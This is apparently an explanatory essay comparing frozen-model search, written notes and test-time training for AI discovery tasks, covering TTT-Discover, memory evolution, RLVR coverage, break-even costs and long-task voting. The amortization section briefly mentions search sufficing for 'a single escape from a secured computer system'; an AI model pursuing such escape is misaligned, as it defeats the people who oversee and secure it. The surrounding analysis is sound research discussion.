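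How much an archive helps with a new problem depends partly on what it contains. A list of positions for 26 circles is of little use for packing 27. A program that searches for good packings might need only one number changed, and a note on why some arrangements get stuck might help with other shapes too. None of this requires a weight update, as long as the model can recognise when the old program or note applies. If the new problem needs concepts the model doesn't have, Byrnes's objection applies to the notes, though a tool might still help.

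To measure transfer, a researcher could give the system a series of new problems, once with its old archive and once with an empty one, and compare how many samples it needs. Suppose the old archive raises the chance that a sample succeeds from 0.1% to 1%. For a 95% chance of solving a new problem, the system would then need about 300 samples instead of 3,000. If the old archive makes no difference, the system has only stored answers to old problems and must search from scratch on each new one.

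## Does updating the weights beat frozen search on the same problem?

If Byrnes is right that real understanding has to be in the weights, a search should go better when the weights change during it. Several research groups have tried this by training a model on its own attempts at a problem while it is still working on it, a method called test-time training.

### Training on a single problem

In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) built TTT-Discover around gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download and train. At each step, as in an evolutionary search, the software picks eight earlier solutions from its archive, and the model writes 64 attempts to improve on each, or 512 in total. A verifier scores them. The software then adjusts only a small set of extra weights added to the network, making attempts like the best ones more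 likely, and the changed model writes the next 512. A run of 50 steps produces 25,600 attempts and costs about $500.

Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average score, but a search needs only one excellent result. Suppose one approach always scores 10, while another scores 20 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. The safe approach has the higher average, 10 against 2, but a hundred attempts with the risky one will almost certainly include a 20. TTT-Discover trains the model to maximise

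ln E[e^(βR)]

where R is the score of an attempt, E is the average over attempts, and β sets how strongly the training favours high scores. Dividing the result by β puts it on the same scale as the scores. The safe approach is then worth 10 whatever β is, while the risky one is worth 4.9 if β is 0.1 and 17.7 if β is 1. The software changes β during the run, because a large value makes early training unstable and a small one gives too weak a signal later, when improvements are tiny.

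The rule for choosing which solutions to build on also favours exceptional results. It gives each solution s in the archive a priority of

Q(s) + c · P(s) · √(1 + T) / (1 + n(s))

Q(s) is the best score that any attempt starting from s has reached, and P(s) is larger for solutions that rank higher in the archive. n(s) is the number of times the software has built on s or its descendants, T is the total number of such expansions, and c is a constant. A solution gets high priority if it has led to a high score, or if it ranks high in the archive and the software has rarely built on it.

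For comparison, Yuksekgonul and colleagues had the frozen model write 25,600 independent attempts and kept the best. On some problems they gave the same budget to OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve.

| Problem | Best human result | Best earlier AI result | Best of 25,600 | OpenEvolve | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380965 | 0.380876 |
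| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.50973 | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50719 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9449 | 0.9591 |
| TriMul kernel, microseconds (lower) | 1,371 | – | 5,390 | – | 1,161 |
| Geometry contest, points (higher) | 566,997 | 558,026 | 554,171 | – | 567,062 |
| Scheduling contest, million points (higher) | 847.7 | 848.37 | 772.4 | – | 848.41 |
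| Removing noise from cell data (higher) | 0.64 | – | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Erdős's problem is to split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two sets of equal size so that no difference between a member of one set and a member of the other occurs too often. The two inequalities come from analysis. In all three of these problems, a solution is a function that proves a bound. TriMul is a calculation used in the protein-structure program AlphaFold.

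Yuksekgonul and colleagues report every problem they tried. TTT-Discover missed the record on the second inequality, only equalled the best known circle packings, and was not significantly better than the best human entry in a second kernel contest. Its lead over independent sampling varied widely. The trained model's TriMul kernel was 4.6 times as fast as the best of 25,600 samples, but on Erdős's problem plain sampling alone beat AlphaEvolve. Eric Sun, an expert reviewer, cautioned that a better score for removing noise may not lead to new biological insights, so the value of the gain in the last row depends on how well the benchmark measures what biologists need.

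Yuksekgonul and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison with OpenEvolve is unfair to evolutionary search. OpenEvolve's prompts grow very long, so the limit of about 33,000 tokens for prompt and answer together cut off many answers. The team left the prompts unchanged to stay faithful to the original program.

A better comparison comes from the TriMul task, where the researchers repeated the search with parts of TTT-Discover switched off. These times come from the researchers' own test computer, so they differ slightly from the contest results above.

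| Version | Fastest kernel, microseconds |
|---|---|
| Independent attempts, no training | 5,352 |
| Training, with every attempt starting from scratch | 5,274 |
| Archive, no training | 2,061 |
| Archive, training for a high average score | 1,986 |
| Archive, training with a fixed β | 1,484 |
| Full training, simpler rule for choosing from the archive | 1,329 |
| Full TTT-Discover | 1,203 |

The archive alone made the best kernel 2.6 times as fast, while training alone made it less than 2% faster. Adding training to the archive cut the time by another 42%. Most of that gain depended on favouring exceptional attempts, since training for a high average saved only 4%. When the weights stayed fixed, both the average and the best score stopped improving during the run. The best kernel found with the archive but no training was also much slower than the best human kernel, which took 1,371 microseconds.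 This is the strongest evidence here that a frozen search can stall where a trained model keeps improving, but it comes from one problem, and a frozen search that made better use of its archive might not have stalled.

### Notes instead of training

In October 2026, Liu, Chen and colleagues tried to build such a search in *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* They kept TTT-Discover's archive, selection rule and verifier, but replaced the training with notes that the frozen model writes about its own attempts. Their method, Test-Time Memory Evolution, updates two sets of notes every two steps.

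The first set contains practical guidelines. The model reads a summary of recent successes and failures and proposes up to three lessons, each stating when it applies, why, and what to do. One lesson is that a function for drawing random numbers does not accept a certain setting, so the program should convert the numbers afterwards. The software keeps at most 24 guidelines and deletes any that have not come up again for 20 steps.

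The second set contains strategies. Whenever an edit improves a program, the model compares the two versions and describes the idea behind the change in terms that could apply to a different program. It then groups similar ideas. For each program it will improve next, the model picks a promising strategy and writes an instruction for applying it there. Half of the new attempts follow that instruction, and the other half get only the guidelines.

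Liu and colleagues made the same replacement in *ThetaEvolve* (2025), an earlier open-source system that adds test-time training to an AlphaEvolve-style search. In its experiments, training consistently beat frozen search across four problems and two models. The last three rows of the table come from ThetaEvolve, and the rest from TTT-Discover.

| Problem | Model | Frozen, no notes | Trained | Frozen, with notes |
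|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős (lower is better) | Qwen3-8B | 0.380957 | 0.380932 | 0.380927 |
| Erdős (lower) | gpt-oss-120b | 0.380945 | 0.380876 | 0.380862 |
| First inequality (lower) | Qwen3-8B | 1.505242 | 1.50525 | 1.504329 |
| First inequality (lower) | gpt-oss-120b | 1.505966 | 1.50287 | 1.502745 |
| Second inequality (higher) | Qwen3-8B | 0.944771 | 0.9472 | 0.949248 |
| Second inequality (higher) | gpt-oss-120b | 0.953682 | 0.9591 | 0.960784 |
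| Second inequality (higher) | DeepSeek's version of Qwen3-8B | 0.947375 | 0.9469 | 0.948148 |
| Third inequality (lower) | DeepSeek's version of Qwen3-8B | 1.519277 | 1.4930 | 1.464224 |
| Matrix with a large determinant (higher) | DeepSeek's version of Qwen3-8B | 0.571085 | 0.5764 | 0.579938 |

Notes gave the best result in all nine rows. Most of the margins are small, but so are the gains from training. For example, on Erdős's problem with gpt-oss-120b, training improved on the frozen search by 0.000069 and notes improved on it by 0.000083. With Qwen3-8B, a small open model, notes also used 83% to 85% less computation than training, including all the work of writing and choosing them. They took 48% to 58% less time, excluding the time spent on verification.

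The trained scores come from the earlier papers, so differences in set-up could account for some of the margins. For instance, Yuksekgonul and colleagues report a 10-minute limit for running each mathematical program, whereas Liu and colleagues allowed 1,000 seconds (about 17 minutes) and list the same limit for the original system. In two rows, the frozen search without notes did at least as well as training, which suggests luck or set-up can matter as much as the method. The experiments based on ThetaEvolve used a single random seed, and Oved and colleagues found that rankings from single runs can be misleading.

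Liu and colleagues also combined notes with training on two of the problems, and both results were worse than with notes alone. On the second inequality, the combination did slightly worse than a search with neither. They take this as support for using notes in place of training. Another possible explanation is that the trained model also wrote the notes, and training it to produce high-scoring programs made it worse at writing them.

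All five problems ask for a mathematical construction that a computer can score exactly. Liu and colleagues did not test notes on the TriMul kernel, where training had helped most. These problems also don't test Byrnes's claim about learning a new field. TTT-Discover improved the known bound in Erdős's problem with a program that combines gradient descent with random changes and simulated annealing, an old technique that sometimes accepts a worse solution to avoid getting stuck. A model that already knows these techniques may need only a reminder of which combinations have worked. The training was also limited, since 50 small weight updates are hardly comparable to the 20 years of study in Byrnes's example.

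### Training a small adviser

Outside mathematics there is more evidence that training helps. *Evolving in Thought Space* (Jiang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between two models. A small model, Qwen3-8B, describes in words a change to a program and is trained during the search. A much stronger frozen model, GLM-5.2, writes the code.

The test problems were packing irregular shapes, scored out of 100 for how much of the space the shapes fill, and the TriMul kernel.

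| Version | Packing score (higher is better) | TriMul, microseconds (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained adviser | 91.89 | 1,226 |
| Frozen adviser | 84.85 | 1,257 |
| Trained adviser that also sees a second earlier solution | 82.12 | 1,167 |
| Small model trained to write whole programs itself | 41.63 | 9,665 |

Training the adviser raised the packing score by seven points but made the kernel only 2.5% faster. Showing the adviser a summary of a second solution helped the kernel more than training did, but lowered the packing score below that of a frozen adviser. The contents of the prompt can evidently matter as much as whether the weights change. The last row shows that training doesn't make up for a weak model, at least in a short run.

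Searching with a stronger frozen model can also beat training a weaker one. Jiang and colleagues ran TTT-Discover's published kernel on their own system, where it took 1,262 microseconds. K-Search used GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro without training either, and its kernel took 1,131 microseconds on the same system. Most people cannot retrain closed models like these, but they can pay for samples and keep notes. They may have to choose between training a weaker open model and searching with a stronger frozen one, unless they train a small adviser for the stronger model. Jiang and colleagues did this with a 14-billion-parameter adviser and reached 1,129 microseconds, about the same as K-Search.

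Training becomes less attractive when each attempt takes a lot of compute to check. TTT-Discover needs 512 scored attempts for every weight update. Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *PACEvolve++*, point out that one such update can require more compute than an entire frozen search designed to use few attempts. This matters for tasks where scoring a single candidate means training another model or running a large simulation, which can take minutes or hours.

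Yan and colleagues also describe how training can go wrong late in a search, when most candidates are slight variations on the same good program. A common training method takes each score's distance from the group's average and divides it by the group's standard deviation. Scores may differ by 0.1 early on and by 0.0001 later, but the division makes both differences count equally. If the later difference is only measurement noise, the model trains on noise. To avoid this, PACEvolve++ gradually switches to rewarding candidates for what they add to the best results found so far. The researchers report that their trained adviser beat a leading frozen system on three tasks: balancing the load on computers that run a large model, recommending products and predicting which protein variants work well.

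Updating the weights still requires a good verifier. TTT-Discover works only with graded scores, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues leave pass/fail tasks and tasks without a reliable test to future work. If all 512 attempts fail and get the same score, training gets no more information from them than a frozen search does.

### When the task changes

On one problem with a precise score, good notes can match training at a much lower cost. Notes have done worse when a system had to move from one task to another. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* tested eight methods on Qwen3-8B over sequences of tasks. Two methods rewrote only the prompt, and the others trained weights or compressed what the model had read.

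To measure forgetting and transfer, let R(i, j) be the accuracy on task j after the model has finished stage i, with R(0, j) the accuracy before any stage. For a sequence of K tasks,

backward transfer = average of R(K, k) − R(k, k) for k = 1 to K − 1

forward transfer = average of R(k − 1, k) − R(0, k) for k = 2 to K

Suppose a system answers 30% of finance questions correctly at first, 35% after training on software tools, 70% after training on finance, and 40% after final training on biology. Finance then contributes +5 points to forward transfer, because tool training raised the score from 30% to 35% before any finance training. It contributes −30 points to backward transfer, because the score fell from 70% to 40% after the finance training.

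The first experiment used this sequence, with 500 training examples per subject. GEPA, in which a model reflects on its mistakes and rewrites the prompt, raised finance performance by almost 40% during the finance stage, but nearly all of that gain disappeared after biology. Self-distillation, which trains the model on new examples while keeping it close to its own previous version, was the only method that finished all three subjects at or above its starting level.

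Some of GEPA's loss may reflect answer formatting more than knowledge. Each subject required a different answer format, and answers in the wrong format scored zero, so a prompt rewritten for biology could cause the model to lose credit for correct finance answers. The experiment also carried forward only the latest prompt. A system with an archive could save the finance prompt and reload it whenever it detected a finance question.

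An old prompt is less useful when the next task is unfamiliar. In another experiment, the model read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020, one year at a time, and predicted whether each company's share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. With self-distillation, accuracy on years the model had not yet reached rose from about 50% to about 62%. Accuracy fell with the two prompt-based methods, and GEPA's prompt filled up with generic advice on reading financial reports. With only 50 test reports per year, the standard error for a single year is about 7 percentage points, so the 62% is weak evidence. A common form of reinforcement learning also got worse on later years, even though it updated the weights.

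Training did not always give the best results. GEPA scored highest at learning facts that had changed on Wikipedia, although it worsened some of the model's answers about facts that had stayed the same. On sequences of three linked tasks in an email program, a written playbook raised the success rate of a larger Qwen model from 32.4% to 46.5%. That test had no held-out tasks, so the playbook may have helped partly because it described the same tasks the model was tested on. Apart from the email tasks, all these results come from one small model with its written reasoning switched off, and a larger model might make better use of notes.

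Other work suggests that training on search attempts can produce skills that carry over. Models that *ThetaEvolve* had trained on one problem also made faster progress and reached better results on problems they hadn't trained on. *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (2025) describes SOAR, a system built on this effect. SOAR works on ARC puzzles, in which a few pairs of grids illustrate a hidden rule and the model has to write a program that turns each input grid into the right output. The model writes and refines many candidate programs and trains on those attempts. The improved model then searches again, which produces better training data for the next round.

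Notes might carry over too, especially strategies written to fit more than one program. But Liu and colleagues started every run with empty notes, so their system had to find its strategies from scratch for each problem.

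## When is it cheaper to learn a skill than to search again?

Training a system like SOAR is worth the compute only if there are more puzzles to solve afterwards. Amortization means using compute once to learn a skill so that each later use needs little. Search needs no compute for training, but it has to run in full for every puzzle.

### The break-even point

Let T be the cost of training, s the cost of solving one task by search, and c the cost of solving it with the learned skill. After N tasks, a searcher has spent Ns and a learner has spent T + Nc. The two are equal when

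N = T / (s − c)

Suppose training costs $10,000, solving each task by search costs $100, and solving it with the learned skill costs $1. Training pays for itself after 10,000/99, or about 101 tasks, and each later task saves $99. If the task comes up only once, search costs $100 and learning costs $10,001.

The gap between s and c matters a lot. If cheaper computing cuts the price of a search to $2, training takes 10,000 tasks to pay off. Tasks done by every copy count towards N, because a developer can train one model and then copy its weights. If a thousand copies each do one such task a day, they reach 10,000 in ten days.

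N counts only distinct tasks, because someone who has to open the same combination lock again can just write down 742. The formula also assumes that search and training both succeed. If search would never find a good enough solution, training can be worthwhile even for a single task. For example, a run of TTT-Discover costs $500 and produces a better answer to one problem, not cheaper answers to later ones. But if a search would work, someone who needs only one success, such as a single escape from a secured computer system, has little reason to pay for training.

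### Search without prior knowledge

A search with a language model is affordable largely because the model has already learned so much. In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin described a method that starts with no knowledge of the problem at all. Levin's universal search runs every possible program side by side, and a program that is L bits long (a bit is a single 0 or 1) gets a share of about 1/2^L of the computing time. If a program of L bits can produce and check a solution in t steps, the search finds it within roughly

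2^L × t steps

Each extra bit therefore doubles the time. Here is how long the search takes if the solution runs in 1,000 steps and the computer does a billion steps a second.

| Length of the program | Time to find it |
|---|---|
| 20 bits | 1 second |
| 30 bits | 18 minutes |
| 40 bits | 13 days |
| 50 bits | 36 years |
| 100 bits | 40 million billion years |

As ordinary text, 100 bits is about 12 characters. Even a short function for the median takes around 100 characters, or 800 bits. The search would still be hopeless even though many different programs compute a median and any of them would do.

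Prior knowledge shortens the search by making some programs more likely than others. If it gives the solution a probability P instead of 1/2^L, the time falls to about t/P, so each bit of useful knowledge halves the search time. Ten bits cut it by a factor of about a thousand, from the table's 36 years to 13 days.

A frozen model contains a great deal of such knowledge. Suppose it writes an 800-bit function correctly in one sample out of 100. Since 2^6.6 is about 100, the search has to supply only 6.6 bits, and training has supplied the other 793. The developer paid for that training once, and each user pays only for samples. A success rate of one in a million leaves about 20 bits to the search, which is feasible if each sample can be tested quickly. A rate of one in a trillion leaves about 40 bits, and at a tenth of a cent per sample, a trillion samples would cost a billion dollars. So search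 by frozen copies replaces only a small part of the learning that a task requires, because the original training has already done the rest.

### Training on what a search finds

Search and training can also alternate. In 2017 Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber tried a cycle they called expert iteration on the board game Hex. A neural network suggests moves immediately, and a slower search uses those suggestions to look ahead and find better moves. Training then teaches the network to suggest the better moves immediately, and the improved network guides a stronger search. In the formula, each round turns moves that take s to produce into moves that take c. SOAR follows the same cycle with ARC puzzles.

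AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced later that year, made the idea famous. According to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), AlphaZero's network estimates how good a position is and which moves look promising, and these estimates guide a search through the tree of future moves. The network starts with random weights and learns from games the program plays against itself using this search. The program ends up playing better than people without learning from any human games.

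Yuksekgonul and colleagues cite Go as a case where learning overtook search. AlphaZero only partly supports this, because it learns from its own searches and still searches before each move.

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much search a program can replace with more training. He used Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. He trained about 200 AlphaZero networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, then varied the size of the search during play on the largest board from 1 to 512 positions. Each tenfold increase in training let the program play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search, down to the minimum of one position.

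We can put this exchange rate into the break-even formula. Suppose a program has had 10,000 units of training and uses 100 units of search per game. Increasing the training tenfold takes another 90,000 units and cuts the search to 6.7 units per game, so it breaks even after about 960 games. Another tenfold increase takes 900,000 more units but saves only 6.2 units per game, so it breaks even after about 145,000 games. Heavy training therefore makes sense for skills that many users need every day, and much less sense for skills that are rarely needed.

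Jones had expected computing during play to help much more than the same amount of computing during training, because a search deals with one position while training has to prepare for all of them. He also found that a player with twice as much computing as its opponent wins about two thirds of the time. The same would happen if that player drew twice as many random numbers as its opponent and the highest number won, which is best-of-n with a perfect verifier. Jones treats the match as a possible coincidence. Hex also has simple rules and a clear winner, so the rate of 10 to 15 may not apply to language models.

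### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

Developers now improve most language models with a similar cycle, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model makes several attempts at each problem, a verifier marks them right or wrong, and training makes the right ones more likely. Researchers disagree about what this adds to the base model, which has only learned to predict text. Training may only avoid repeating a search that frozen copies could do, because the base model would eventually produce the same answers. But more samples won't replace training if it creates abilities that the base model lacks.

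*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with trained versions on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one sample, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 percentage points at 128 samples.

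An example with two problems shows how this can happen.

| | Base model, success rate per sample | Trained model, success rate per sample |
|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 5% | 60% |
| Problem B | 1% | 0.001% |
| Average with 1 sample | 3% | 30% |
| Average coverage with 256 samples | 96% | 50% |

Training made the solution to A much more common but almost eliminated the rare solution to B. With one sample, the gain on A matters far more than the loss on B. With 256 samples, the base model solves A anyway and usually solves B too.

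With so many samples, a model could reach a correct answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems that the models had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The results were similar in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests. On a hard mathematics contest, the trained model solved almost no problems that the base model had not. In one training run, the one-sample success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while coverage with 256 samples fell.

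Yue and colleagues got a different result when they tested distillation. A model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, did better than its base model at every number of samples. So weight updates can expand what a model is able to solve, at least if the training material contains something new to it. Yue's team left open whether much longer reinforcement learning would do the same.

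### Getting similar results by sampling

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to reproduce the effect of training without changing any weights. Their method, power sampling, raises the base model's probability for each whole answer to the fourth power, so an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

Power sampling differs from reducing the randomness of each token. Suppose one opening word leads to a single answer with a probability of 40%, and another leads to three answers with a probability of 20% each. Reducing the randomness of each token favours the second word, because its answers add up to 60%. Power sampling with an exponent of 4 favours the first, because 0.4⁴ is about five times as large as 3 × 0.2⁴.

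Nobody can list all possible answers, so the software approximates this. It writes a block of 192 tokens, picks a random point in the text so far, and rewrites everything after it. It then chooses between the old and new versions using a rule that favours the more likely text. After ten attempts, it moves to the next block. The method needs no verifier. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B with one final answer per question.

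| Test | Base model | Less random tokens | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| GPQA (science) | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |

Much of what training added was already available from the base model, and reducing the randomness alone gave two thirds of the gain on MATH500. The programming comparison is weaker evidence, because the trained model had practised only on mathematics. For a third model, Phi-3.5-mini, training barely improved mathematics and made programming worse, so power sampling's large lead there is partly due to the poor results of training. Power sampling also kept the base model's variety, and with many samples it solved more MATH500 problems than the trained model.

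On MATH500, power sampling generated 8.84 times as many tokens as an ordinary answer, so a trained model saves the equivalent of 7.84 answers per question. One training pass through the 7,500 problems, with eight attempts each, takes 60,000 answers. The savings make up for one pass after about 7,700 questions and for 20 passes after about 153,000. The real figures are higher because updating the weights also takes computation. A popular chatbot would pass either number quickly, but someone with a few hundred hard questions would do better to sample. Power sampling also needs relatively more tokens as answers get longer. With the same settings, an answer ten times as long would need about 88 times as many tokens as an ordinary answer of that length, a serious drawback for models that reason at length. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) compares its own variant of the method with three others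 from the same year, so researchers are still developing it.

### Evidence for new abilities

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) report in *ProRL* that much longer reinforcement learning finds strategies that the base model never produces, even with extensive sampling. But NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* says that the gains shrank after thousands of steps, and that the model stopped improving or even got worse. The company's next method, BroRL, increases the number of attempts at each problem instead.

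Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, offer an explanation that fits both sets of results. Suppose a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts during training. If its real success rate is one in eight, it is almost certain to solve it within 256 samples. More training on that problem can't raise coverage with 256 samples, but it can make the model's answers less varied and so remove rare solutions to other problems. Only problems with no success in eight attempts offer much room for improvement.

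The training run took Qwen2.5-Math-7B through the MATH training set 20 times. Between the 5th and 20th passes, average one-sample accuracy on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while coverage with 256 samples fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Stopping after five passes would have kept nearly all of the gain in one-sample accuracy and, by the calculation above, cut the break-even point to about 38,000 questions.

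Chen and colleagues also found that some problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others, so the total fell. Some of the apparent gains could be luck, since a problem with a success rate of one in a thousand has a 77% chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts and a 23% chance of being solved at least once in another 256. Luck is a less likely explanation for their second result. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, coverage with 256 samples rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Every attempt at those problems had failed, so training could only make the wrong answers less likely, which left more probability for other answers.

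Their full method, Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), gives most weight to problems that the model has rarely or never solved.

| Test | Base model | Standard training (GRPO) | BBG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, 1 sample | 64.5% | 77.5% | 75.6% |
| MATH-500, 256 samples | 96.2% | 93.0% | 96.6% |
| AIME 2025, 1 sample | 7.4% | 10.8% | 9.9% |
| AIME 2025, 256 samples | 53.3% | 46.7% | 63.3% |

BBG avoids the loss of coverage, but there is little evidence that it adds much. Its 10-point gain over the base model on AIME 2025 is only three problems out of 30. On two other benchmarks, coverage with 256 samples rose by 0.2 points or not at all. All of these results come from models of about 7 billion parameters and one training set. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) likewise found that most of its method's advantage came from still solving problems the base model could already solve.

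Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training improves existing skills, which makes long solutions feasible. If a solution takes 30 steps and the model has a 50% chance of getting each one right, it gets all of them right about once in a billion attempts. At 90% per step, it succeeds in about 4% of attempts. The model has learned no new kind of step, but it can now solve a problem that it couldn't solve before on a limited budget.

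Studies of the networks' internals have not settled the question. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were undetectable early in training and clearly present by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changes the probabilities of the final output but not the model's internal representation of arithmetic errors. Both could be right, since they studied different things.

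Evidence as of 2026 suggests that ordinary reinforcement learning mainly makes existing solutions more likely and loses some rare ones. Longer or better-directed training can add solutions that sampling had not found, though how many is unclear, especially for large models. Because ordinary training can lose rare solutions, someone with a good verifier and thousands of samples may do better with a base model than with its trained version. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes testing base models with many independent samples, and says that some of them solve difficult tasks this way even though they seldom succeed on any one attempt.

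### Learning how to search

A system that searches many different problems might learn to search better. In *Evolution Fine-Tuning*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had a large model, Qwen3.5-397B, run evolutionary searches on 371 tasks, including mathematical constructions, programming contests and fast kernels. They then trained four much smaller models on edits that had improved a program, and tested them in new searches on 22 tasks not used in training.

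The reported average gain is about 10%, but only the largest of the four models reached it in the main comparison, which covers 11 of the tasks. The others gained between 1.6% and 3.4%. Much of the largest model's average gain comes from packing 26 circles, where its score rose from 1.17 to 1.94, still far below the record of about 2.64. Without that task, its average gain is about 4%. One of the smaller models did 62% worse on a matrix problem after training. The results are more convincing on six programming contest problems, where the largest model's average score rose from 32 to 46 out of 100.

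When Lee and colleagues' training data included edits that had failed to improve a program, an 8-billion-parameter model did worse on all three mathematical problems than it had before training. Practice on other tasks made little difference once a model could train on the problem itself. After test-time training, the model with this practice scored 0.380948 on Erdős's problem and the model without it scored 0.380956. The two scored the same on circle packing.

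Collecting the records took about 173,000 edits by the large model, enough for 1,730 searches of 100 edits each. That is a lot of computation for a modest improvement, unless many people use the trained model on many problems. *Large Discovery Models* (2026) applies similar training to the design of antibodies and other molecules. The trained model proposes candidates, and a separate program uses the results so far to estimate how good each one is likely to be.

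In *HARNESSTTT*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026) instead train one model to write a search procedure for a second, frozen model. The procedure can include prompts, new tools and rules for restarting a stalled search. With a frozen 9-billion-parameter model, this raised the circle-packing score from 1.17 to 2.64. It also beat the largest model from *Evolution Fine-Tuning* on all 11 tasks in the comparison.

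Each procedure is written for one task, so it doesn't directly help with a different problem. But another model can use it, because it consists of text and code. When Ma and colleagues gave their procedures to GPT-5.5, it matched or beat the best reported system on 9 of 14 tasks, though GPT-5.5's own ability must explain part of that result.

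## Can many copies carry out one long task?

Most of the searches so far looked for a program or construction that a verifier could score in a single test. Rebuilding a large piece of software or running a research project takes hundreds of steps, and an early mistake can ruin everything that follows.

### Whole attempts and single steps

Suppose a task has 100 steps, a model gets each one right 90% of the time, and a single wrong step spoils the result. The chance of getting all 100 right is 0.9^100, or about one in 38,000. A searcher who can test only the finished result needs about 38,000 attempts on average, or 3.8 million steps. If she can test each step immediately and repeat the ones that fail, each step takes 1/0.9 attempts on average, so the whole task takes about 111 step attempts.

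Many tasks fall between these extremes, with a test available every so often. If a task has s steps, the model gets each right with probability p, and a test follows every m steps, then

expected number of step attempts = s / p^m

For the 100-step task, this gives:

| A test after every | Step attempts needed on average |
|---|---|
| 1 step | 111 |
| 10 steps | 287 |
| 20 steps | 823 |
| 50 steps | 19,400 |
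| 100 steps | 3.8 million |

The compute needed grows exponentially with the number of steps between tests, but only in proportion to the length of the task. With a test after every step, a task ten times as long takes ten times as much compute. If the only test comes at the end, sampling becomes impractical for tasks longer than a few hundred steps.

This calculation underestimates how well models do when they notice and repair their own mistakes along the way. It also assumes that the searcher can always go back to the point before a wrong step, as she can by restoring a saved copy of a program. That makes its results too optimistic for tasks with steps she can't undo, such as sending an email.

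It also assumes a perfect test. If the test accepts 2% of wrong steps, about one accepted step in 450 is wrong. The chance of completing a task without an error is then 80% for 100 steps and 11% for 1,000 steps. Longer tasks therefore need stricter tests at each step.

### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) got a small frozen model through a very long task with no test. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2^20 − 1). Earlier work had found that leading models usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks but almost always failed with more. A model that makes one error per thousand moves has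 less than one chance in 10^455 of getting all 1,048,575 right.

Their system makes a fresh call to the model, GPT-4.1-mini, for every move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model replies with the next move and the resulting position. The software keeps drawing samples until one reply has three more votes than any other. If each sample is right with probability p and all the wrong samples agree with each other, which is the worst case, a lead of k votes picks the right move with probability

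p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

When p is 99.9% and k is 3, the vote picks a wrong move about once in a billion moves, so a million moves have about a 0.1% chance of including an error. If p were 99%, a lead of four votes would keep that chance to about 1%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves. In this worst case p must be above 50%, as with a vote among judges.

The system finished the puzzle without a mistake. A few moves were much harder for the model than the rest for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Such moves are dangerous because several samples may agree on the same wrong answer. Meyerson and colleagues reduced the risk by discarding any reply that was very long or badly formatted, since these replies were wrong more often. This left fewer moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

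The puzzle is unusually easy to divide. The same strategy works for every move, and the researchers supplied it. The position of 20 disks fits in a short prompt and includes all the information needed for the next call. Each move has one right answer, so the software can count votes by looking for exact matches. In a research project, the next experiment may depend on a judgement about everything learned so far, and two good researchers might choose differently. Meyerson and colleagues say they tested the execution of a plan and not the ability to devise one, which they call insight. They also leave open whether some important problems cannot be divided this way.

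Extra copies of the model can vote at the same time, but they can't vote on a move until they have the position produced by the previous one. If a round of voting took one second, the puzzle would take 12 days, however many copies were available.

### Why width cannot always replace depth

In a treasure hunt where each clue gives the location of the next, a thousand people are hardly faster than one, because nobody can look for the seventh clue before someone has read the sixth. Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Think!*, studied a mathematical version of this problem. A model receives a starting point, two possible destinations, and a list of links between numbered points, which form two separate networks. It has to say which destination is connected to the start, and a guess is right half the time.

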